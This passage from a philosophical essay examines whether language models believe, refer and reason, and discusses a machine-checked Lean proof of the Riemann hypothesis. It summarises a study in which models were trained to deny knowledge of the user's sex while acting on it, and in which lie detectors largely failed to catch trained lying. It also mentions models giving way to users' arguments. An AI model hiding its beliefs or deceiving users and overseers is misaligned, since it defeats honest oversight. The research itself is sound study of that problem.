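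However, the test was severe. The researchers held five conversations with each model about each claim, and counted the model as giving way if it abandoned the claim or suspended judgment in any of them. They do not report how often models gave way, and they did not try the same arguments on people. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a group's plainly wrong judgment about the length of a line roughly a third of the time, and some admitted afterwards that they had not believed it. The models may likewise have been accommodating the user. Better training seems to have reduced the problem between the two rounds, so the results are a poor guide to models released since February 2026.

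Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the tested claims were not *core* beliefs, meaning beliefs so central that a person keeps them even without a good reply to an objection. Most beliefs are easier to give up. If someone tells you that your friend has moved away from Germany, you will probably accept it, even though you believed he lived there. The study therefore suggests that any beliefs the models had were unstable, but doesn't show that they had none. This instability makes the models a worse fit for the stereotype on Schwitzgebel's view, while the representational view leaves the question open until someone looks inside the network at the moment the model abandons the claim.

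A model can also act on an assumption while denying it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained some models to treat the user as a woman and others to treat the user as a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's sex. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. The better of the two base models showed the trained assumption in 78% of new tasks where it was relevant. The translation and the denial would both make sense if the model believed the user was a woman and wanted to hide it.

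Truth probes, which should help show whether a model believes what it asserts, did badly in tests by Cooney and colleagues. The researchers tried three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. When a prompt told a model to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was between 81% and 85%. When a model had been trained to lie, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is guessing. A separate model that read the chain of thought scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared there. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

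### From answering to knowing

If Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are right, nobody needs a probe to find out whether ChatGPT has beliefs. They start from what any user can observe: asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes. They then connect such acts to other mental states:

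1. Anything that keeps getting different questions about a subject right has some knowledge of that subject.
2. Anything that knows something believes it.
3. Anything that answers questions performs actions, because answering is an action.
4. Anything that performs actions has intentions, and so has goals.
5. Anything that can choose actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, with beliefs, desires and plans. They claim that its answers are strong evidence for these states, not that answering *consists* in having them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though there could be an innocent explanation. In the same way, they say, Searle's room and Block's machine show only that good answers could mislead us.

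The argument depends mostly on the step from answering a question to knowing the answer. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that the model Claude has answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that Adam could then never find out what anyone knows, since a teacher marking an exam infers knowledge from answers in the same way. He would also have to treat Claude's correct answers as a fluke, and would have no reason to expect more of them.

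However, "answer" can mean two things. In one sense, it means producing the right reply. A pocket calculator does this reliably, showing 1,692 for 47 × 36, but few people would say that it knows any arithmetic. In a fuller sense, answering a question requires understanding it. It is easy to infer knowledge from an answer of this kind, but a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed a model giving one.

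Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at recognising minds, with a success rate well above 99%, and note that ELIZA never fooled anyone for long. But people built that record when only humans could hold a long conversation. Putnam's Oscar was just as good at recognising water in 1750, and he would still have been wrong about a jar of XYZ. A good record with familiar things is weak evidence that people can judge a new kind of thing correctly, especially one that developers have trained to produce the signs by which we recognise minds.

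Adam does not have to call the correct answers a fluke either. He can say that training linked "capital of France" to "Paris", which explains why he can rely on Claude for other well-known capitals. But that link would not lead him to expect Claude to choose the right trains too, or to notice that a visitor to the Louvre is already in the capital. Correct answers therefore seem to be weak evidence of knowledge when a model has only given stock answers to stock questions, and much stronger evidence when the same fact guides it in many different tasks.

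### Less demanding kinds of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest position. They agree that the widespread habit of crediting models with mental states is some evidence that models have them. But they think later findings could overturn this evidence, and that it is stronger for some states than for others. Plausible theories of belief, desire and knowledge, such as Fodor's, require fairly little of a system. Consciousness probably requires much more, so they advise more caution in attributing it to models.

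They accept that Fodor's theory may be incomplete as an account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion. But they think it describes a real but simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. A model has F-beliefs if its internal states meet Fodor's conditions, whatever else it lacks. In terms of the argument from samples, human beliefs would belong both to this broad kind and to a narrower, richer one. Unless the broad kind helps explain what people and models do, the position is only a stipulation.

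They support the wide reading by analogy with the word "plant". Biologists followed ordinary use in applying the word to a large natural kind, the green plants, rather than to smaller ones that would have left out many familiar examples. They suggest that if people readily speak of models' beliefs, we should likewise look for a kind of belief wide enough to include models. But the example also shows the limits of this method, because people called kelp a plant too, and biologists decided that it wasn't one.

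Their case is stronger against critics who cite particular failures. For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake has more to do with how it receives text than with a gap in its understanding. A failure counts against a capacity only if the lack of that capacity is the best explanation for it. The same standard applies to the model that agrees about Lyon, since a strong tendency to please the user might explain its answer just as well as the absence of a belief.

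In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein were less sure about belief. They argued that models have robust internal representations, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act. Stable dispositions matter because beliefs guide action only in combination with desires. If a model pursues one aim in one conversation and the opposite in the next, for no reason that an interpreter can find, it has no settled desires to combine with its representation of Paris. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this doubt for single decisions, but they do not show that a model keeps the same aims through a long task.

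David Chalmers suggests a way to study these states without first settling what belief requires. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim, such as believing or hoping that it is true. An AI system might lack beliefs in the full sense, for example if belief requires consciousness, but it could still have what Chalmers calls generalised attitudes. These are also directed at claims, and they function enough like beliefs or desires to explain the system's behaviour. He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running record of such states in a system. For the model that gave way about Lyon, the log might show whether it had stopped treating Paris as the capital, or still did but had acquired the goal of ending the argument.

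## Whether a model's own words refer to anything

People dispute whether the word "reasoning" applies to language models, but the word also appears in the models' own output. After solving a puzzle, a model may write, "I reasoned through the constraints one at a time." This sentence can be true or false only if its words refer to something, as "Paris" refers to a city. Some philosophers and linguists think a model's words refer to nothing.

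### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument for doubting that a model's words refer to anything in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at noticing patterns and in time can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and sends its own replies, which work well for small talk. But when a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

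Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of language (marks or sounds) and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language. They argue that the octopus in their thought experiment can't learn meaning because it has encountered only form, and they conclude that a model trained only on text can't either.

The bear example has held up poorly, since current models give sensible advice in emergencies they know only through text. But the argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, takes Bender and Koller to hold that even an octopus that used "coconut" perfectly would not know what the word meant.

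Whether the octopus's *messages* mean anything is a separate question. If it sends "The coconuts are ripe", the islander will go and look at the coconuts, and we would naturally say the message was about them, whatever the octopus knew. Bender and Koller did not directly consider this, but others have gone further and concluded that a model's words can't refer, because its only input is form and form doesn't determine reference.

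### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use externalism to resist this conclusion. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a message with the same words. Luke has heard of Peano only from reading that sentence, which is false because Gödel proved the result.

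Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, although he has never met the man and couldn't tell him from Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined the reference, the word would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Unlike the ants, who have said nothing about anyone, Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen then apply this to models:

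1. A speaker can refer to something without having met it, being able to recognise it or knowing anything true and substantial about it.
2. The speaker's word refers to that thing because of the history that connects the community's use of the word with it.
3. People with such words wrote the text on which a model trains, so the text has a history of this kind.
4. A model's words can therefore refer too, if the model receives them in the right way.

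On this view, the argument from form goes wrong because the training text is more than a set of shapes. The name "Peano" is in the text because people were writing about Peano. A model can't detect this history, but neither could Luke, and no one in 1750 could detect that "water" referred to H2O. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth each trained a network on everything written on their own planet before 1750, and the two libraries matched letter for letter. The networks could have identical weights, yet "water" would refer to H2O in the Earth network's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth network's output.

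Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models converse in ordinary ways and can draw simple inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. They don't claim to have established that models receive words in the right way. They also describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to the view that reference requires seeing or touching things. But Izzy is human and presumably means something by what he writes, so the example doesn't show that a system with no intentions could refer.

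### Kripke's aardvark

Kripke held that the receiver of a name has to intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. In his example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, although the name came from people who were.

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument for reference leaves out the intention to defer to other speakers. Ostertag thinks a word's history alone isn't enough to make a model's use of it refer. A defender of models can try to show that they have this intention, or can deny that reference depends on deferring to other speakers, as Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have done.

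His argument is about why "water" refers to what it does. A good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another has to cite a difference between them. We can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ by saying that English speakers have always been surrounded by H2O and never by XYZ. But this doesn't explain why it refers to H2O rather than *oxygen*, because there was also oxygen in everything they called water. Appealing to ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen water, may not solve this, because deferring seems to involve an attitude towards chemists, and chemists themselves use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

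This is the qua problem again, and Ostertag is right that contact isn't enough. But the problem arises mainly for the people who gave "water" its reference, whose interests and intentions could help to solve it. By the time the word reached a model's training text, it already referred to water and not to oxygen. Kripke's question of whether each new user must intend to keep the reference remains.

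### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that anyone who uses a word needs an intention for it to refer to something. They begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is still false, because she meant the animal. If her intention settles what "bat" refers to even here, the word would refer to neither kind of bat when a system without intentions produced the same sentence.

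They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of letters could have meant anything, and it has a meaning only under some community's conventions. In Britain "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canada it means something to wear. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean and some intention to communicate. These attitudes can be implicit, so a child can have them without any concept of a convention. They argue that models don't have even implicit attitudes of this sort, because models are trained only to predict tokens and contain no information about what the tokens stand for.

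Some of their evidence about models is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the network's starting vector for the word. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a transformer then replaces the starting vector for a word such as "bank" with one that depends on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT in which the resulting vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters, one for each sense. If a model writes that Kim won't eat the kiwi, researchers could therefore check whether the network's vector for "kiwi" represents the fruit or the bird.

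Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University uses only the likelihoods of token sequences, not information about the two places. The Dallas experiment counts against this description, because researchers changed the model's answer by replacing its internal state for Texas. It is debatable whether such a state is an implicit belief, but ruling this out because the model was trained to predict tokens would be the redescription fallacy.

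Their general point is harder to answer. Even if a network has separate clusters for the two kinds of bat, something must make one of them about flying mammals. An externalist will again appeal to the history of the training text, which brings back the disagreement about intentions.

### Design in place of intention

Koch accepts for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and tries to show that their words refer anyway. He separates the moment when a speaker picks up a name from her later uses of it. Those later uses are almost automatic. People rarely intend to use "Obama" as others do, and the name still refers as long as they don't decide to use it for something else. A model with no intentions meets this condition.

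Koch agrees that when a speaker first picks up a name, something has to tie her future use of it to other people's. In humans this is normally an intention, but he thinks that in models their design provides the tie. Developers build a model to keep using words as its training text uses them, so the reference passes from the text to the output. Koch applies this to names and to words whose reference people fix by samples, such as "gold", "money" and "point guard". The philosopher Jessica Pepp has likewise defended an account on which reference can be borrowed without an intention.

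Koch's claim that the design rules out cases like the aardvark seems too strong. If a user asks for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, a model will write one, and "Napoleon" in the story won't refer to the emperor. The design makes models follow ordinary usage by default, but it also lets them depart from it when the context requires. Koch's account may work for the default cases, but it needs an addition to explain the use of the name in the story.

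Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, makes a different objection. Koch says that models apply words "in just the same way" as in the training text, and Green finds this implausible. People who call a beach ball red can usually see it. People also use words to apologise and to warn, and Koch doesn't claim that models can do this. But Koch's argument requires only that a model's words have the same reference as people's, not that models do everything people do with them. A person blind from birth, for example, can refer to the colour red without ever having seen it.

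Green prefers a simpler argument, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act. A speaker performs one by uttering words as words of a language, following its grammar. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar but not the vocabulary might say "Mbwa anabweka", aware only that it is a noun followed by a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, and if a dog is barking, the speaker has said something true without knowing what it was. By contrast, dust that settled on a table in the same shape would not be words. Green argues that models are sensitive to grammar, so they perform phatic acts and their words keep their usual meanings.

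This avoids any claim about how models resemble people. It also covers words such as "if" and "every", which don't name anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a model utters its strings *as* words of English, because they think this also requires an implicit attitude to the language. Sensitivity to grammar might not be enough, because someone could follow the grammar of a made-up code whose terms mean nothing.

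### Photocopiers, thermostats and naming practices

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an article in the journal nonsite, rejects Koch's account of training. It argues that a model uses posts from the internet only as data on which words follow which, not as sentences about people. Similarly, someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't need to know what the philosophers were saying. A model therefore can't join the chain of communication that leads back to Peano. The article still concludes that a model's output has meaning, because the model's designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences. In the same way, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature without intending anything.

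The part of this argument that concerns training is not convincing. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A photocopier responds only to light and dark, and has even less to do with sentences than a language model does. So a machine can pass on reference without treating its input as language. (The article also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence, as the article partly recognises.)

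Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that picks single words at random from a library and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word is a copy and may refer, but they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together. A language model's sentences don't come together by luck, since a model trained on sensible text produces sensible text and one trained on gibberish produces gibberish. They argue that the model therefore passes on what makes the words meaningful as a sentence, as well as what each word refers to. On this view, a model's sentence "Plato was born in 1564" can be meaningful, though false, even if nobody has written it before.

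Grindrod explains why models could depend on human language in this way and still use words meaningfully. Many philosophers have asked whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for a *thought* to be about something. One condition is that the system's history has given it a function concerning the world, as evolution gave frogs a way to catch flies. Grindrod doubts that training on text does this, since a network could learn to predict an invented language whose words stood for nothing. But he thinks that people who conclude from this that the output is meaningless are wrongly applying a theory of thought to words, which, unlike thoughts, can get their meaning from a language that already exists.

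One argument draws on Gareth Evans's account of names. The people who know a baby called Ellen keep the name attached to her by recognising her and correcting one another. People who have only heard of her can use the name because the first group does this. On this account, a model could use "Ellen" meaningfully, but it couldn't help keep the name attached to her.

### Naming a mast

If a model's words refer only because people have already used them, a model shouldn't be able to refer to something by a new name. Lederman and Mahowald describe cases in which models seem to do this. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems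 to refer to Robespierre, although no text had used it for him.

Lederman and Mahowald also give a harder case, which avoids the objection that Robespierre already appears in the training text under his usual name. Suppose a model draws a ship out of slashes and underscores, names the mast on the left "Orrin", and then writes that Orrin is taller than the mast beside it. Nobody can have referred to that mast before, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald did not report running this test, but they reasonably thought the models of 2024 could do it.

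Lederman and Mahowald consider several people whose intentions might give "Orrin" its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training are unlikely candidates, since models without this training can probably do the task too. The model's designers may have intended whatever it printed to be meaningful, much as the maker of a thermometer intends it to report temperatures that nobody has thought of. But another team could have built the same network just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if "Orrin" referred in one case and not in the other. The user who asked for the picture may have intended the names to refer, but Lederman and Mahowald think "Orrin" would still refer if the request had come from a program that generates prompts at random.

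The remaining option, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising, is that a system's words get their meaning from the reader. Cappelen and Dever propose that the words mean whatever would give an interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object that this is too generous. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain", and croaked only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

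These replies vary in strength. Almost everyone who asks a chatbot for a labelled picture wants the labels to refer to parts of it, and so do the chatbot's designers, so human intentions are plausibly enough to make the labels refer in such cases. The prompt that arises by chance is a much stranger case, so people's judgments about it are less reliable. Koch also mentions that a model could introduce a name through a description in existing words. "Orrin", for example, could refer to whatever fits "the mast on the left". But on the standard view, someone has to *intend* the name to stand for whatever fits the description.

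The simplest explanation is that the model intends to call the mast "Orrin". Interpretationists can accept this if the assumption predicts what the model does. One could test this by asking the model to redraw the ship without Orrin, to see which mast disappears, and then asking for a storm that breaks Orrin in half. If the model used the name for the same mast throughout, an interpretationist would have some reason to credit it with an intention, though perhaps a very simple one. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness would not be persuaded. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that such new names don't refer at all, while most of a model's other words do.

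### When a model writes that it is reasoning

The word "reasoning" is an easier case than "Orrin", because people used it long before models did. If Koch, Green or Grindrod is right, it refers to the same thing in a model's output as in human speech. A model's sentence "I am reasoning" would then be about the same thing that sceptics and defenders disagree about. It would be true if and only if the model's process belongs to the kind that the human samples share.

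The fact that a model printed the sentence is very little evidence that it is true. People often describe their thinking in these words, so a model trained on their writing would probably print them whether or not the sentence was true. A sceptic who replies that the sentence is false concedes that it means something, since a sentence has to mean something to be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't give this reply, because on their view the model has made no claim at all.

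The word "I" can't inherit its reference from the training text, where it refers to millions of different people. If it refers to anything in a model's output, it presumably refers to whatever produced the sentence, which might be the network, the chatbot or the single conversation. Searle's room raises the same difficulty. The slips the man hands out are about hamburgers because of how Chinese speakers use the characters, whether or not he understands them. If one of the slips read "I understand Chinese", the sentence would be meaningful, but false if "I" referred to the man. Defenders of the systems reply would say that "I" referred to the whole room, and that the sentence might be true.

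## Proof and understanding in the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A model that writes "I understand this proof" may only be repeating a phrase from its training text, so what it can do with a proof is better evidence of understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, and nobody had read all of it. Several independent programs have since checked every step, so what was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics has been solved. These checks do not establish whether people understand the proof, or whether Claude does.

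### What the computers checked

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, encodes the prime numbers. For numbers s greater than 1 it is the sum

> ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros lie on one vertical line, where the real part is 1/2.

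This limits how irregular the primes can be. Let P(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of that number. If Riemann was right, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

> |P(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π)

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, well within the limit of 550. Computers can count primes much further than this, but only a proof can show that the limit holds for every x.

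Alpöge and Claude expressed their proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, explains that a relatively simple program called a kernel checks a Lean proof. The kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A kernel can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, or contain a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore certified on 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid.

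The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), it means that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording to suit their proof, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib well before the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that their theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

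Several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these kernels also have a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that they accept only valid arguments. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted this version as well. Both versions also prove the corresponding hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions.

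None of these checks explains the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians have good reason to be unhappy with such a result. They say a proof gives its reader a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle she can go through it herself. For most of history she could do this because proofs contained ideas that mathematicians could grasp and share. They conclude that a proof had to be intelligible and shareable to justify belief in the theorem.

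Proofs in journals have gaps and small mistakes, yet they convince experts. De Toffoli and Duede describe the standard explanation, which is that someone could in principle write out every step as a formal proof that a machine could check. On this view, formal proof is the ideal that ordinary proofs approach. They suggest that the large number of machine-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. An editor's summary of their article goes further and presents their view as a new definition of proof, which requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable and to give people insight.

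According to the argument from samples, people learned the word "proof" from examples that were both valid and understandable, such as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Nobody had to decide whether the word required both features, just as Wilson's islanders never had to decide whether an "ave" was a bird or a flying thing. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid, but people do not yet understand it.

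A second manuscript was readable, but its validity was in doubt. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil circulated a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers soon reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said that Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof. Mathematicians do not call an argument a proof if it fails, however readable it is, so the dispute is about whether a proof must be intelligible as well as valid.

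The argument that accepting the proof means taking someone's word for it is weaker than it looks. Sutherland published the files and instructions for checking the proof, and one kernel checked it in just over three minutes on a large computer. Someone who runs the check has to trust the kernel and the hardware, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. The reader of a long human proof has to trust her own attention and memory, which are less reliable than the kernel and the hardware.

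Length is not a decisive objection either. Cutts estimates that reading 17 million lines at an ordinary pace would take more than 13 working years. At the same pace, the 76,000-line version would take about 16 working days. A patient reader could confirm every line of the shorter version and still have no idea why the theorem was true.

The best argument for requiring proofs to be intelligible is that mathematicians want insight from them, not just certainty. Jordan Ellenberg took this position a year before the result. According to Cutts, Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and added, "I just don't care that that exists."

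### Hilbert's definition and the four-colour theorem

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, sets out the formal definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a finite list of statements

> A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

in which each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones of the form B and "if B, then A". The last statement is the theorem. The definition does not mention readers. Lean's logic differs in its details, but a Lean proof meets the same sort of standard.

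Nesterov compares proofs with computer programs. Anyone can now train a neural network that beats a grandmaster at chess, although nobody can tell from its numbers what insight into chess it relies on. People still call the network a program. Perhaps they will also call something a proof when nobody can tell what insight it relies on. But Nesterov concedes that although mathematicians accept Hilbert's definition, they do not write their papers in his system.

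Mathematicians were also proving theorems for more than two thousand years before Hilbert, so people can't have learned the word from his definition. An externalist could treat the definition as a discovery. Chemists found that being H2O underlies the other properties of water, and logicians may have found what makes good proofs reliable. That would explain why a proof makes a theorem certain, but not why mathematicians learn so much more from some proofs than from others. As with Boyle's two kinds of polar bear, someone explaining certainty and someone explaining progress in mathematics may have reason to group proofs differently.

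Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the question to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this as a theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians did accept it, and they now call it the four-colour theorem.

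The acceptance of Appel and Haken's proof shows that a proof can contain steps no person has checked by hand. It does not quite settle the case of the Riemann proof, because people have yet to understand that proof's central idea. People understood Appel and Haken's strategy, including why checking a finite set of arrangements was enough, and needed a computer only for the casework.

Even so, current usage favours calling it a proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao puts it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. In a lecture earlier in the year, which McBurnett quotes, Tao said that a result should eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof", which implies that a first proof is still a proof.

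The disagreement over the word also nearly disappears if the two sides stop using it. They can agree that the hypothesis is true, that the code establishes this, and that nobody can yet explain it well. They would still disagree about what mathematicians should value and reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute faces this question in practice because it offered $1 million for a solution in 2000, and checking the code in Lean again would not help it decide. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided what to do.

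### What people understand so far

People already understand the outline. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small positive ε, throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, from Y to Y^(3/2).
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push such sums above this limit, so there are no zeros there.
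3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry, so that any zero to the left of the line, apart from −2, −4 and so on, would have a partner to the right. There are none to the right, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. The difficult part is the bound on the sums, which the proof obtains from long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein has drafted, with Claude and two other AI systems, a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It reduces the bound to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright.

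Alpöge has said that he released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He did not publish a written version, which he described as more than 250,000 pages of "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. But understanding comes in degrees, and a number theorist who can follow the second and third steps understands something about why the hypothesis is true.

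### Alpöge's part in the work

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He also stresses how much the pair relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing. Business and medicine have nothing comparable. He compares the proof with the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he considers a feat of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

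Alpöge's account supports part of this. He says he guided the search towards a setting like a simpler problem on which they had made progress. After that, he says in a passage McBurnett quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Among other things, Claude suggested using chains of about √x theta lifts for sums of length x, a suggestion that amazed Alpöge.

However, Claude's need for guidance has little bearing on whether it was reasoning when it did its share of the work. A doctoral student may need a supervisor to choose a promising approach and still reason her way through the proof. Marcus's objection does count against giving Claude all the credit, and against inferring that it could manage every stage of such a project alone.

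Lean does not explain the discovery either. Its kernel rejects invalid steps but accepts any valid one, so it would accept a million lines of correct but pointless algebra. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to choose among the valid steps, and a blind search through so many possibilities would never have finished. Deep Blue avoided blind search by using its programmers' rules for judging chess positions, but nobody knew how to write such rules for the Riemann hypothesis.

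Marcus is right that the result does not show how well Claude reasons about contracts or illness, where no program can check each step. But someone can reason well about one subject and badly about another, so a narrow ability to reason is still an ability to reason.

### A result without human guidance

A month earlier, a model had made a major discovery about 3-SAT without a mathematician to guide it. A 3-SAT problem has n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying every choice can take 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 statements.

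Computer scientists had found faster methods, but the time these needed still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method could avoid this growth in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time is

> 2^o(n)

where o(n) stands for a quantity that grows more slowly than n. If that quantity were √n, for example, a problem with 10,000 statements would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. The algorithm also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a Lean version of the proof accompanies it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布* (2026), reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, the model found the core algorithm with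 no human intervention.

This shows that step-by-step human guidance is not essential to discoveries of this importance, although people presumably still chose the problem. It doesn't refute Marcus's claim about the Riemann hypothesis, which may well have been harder to prove without a guide. Torres also cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

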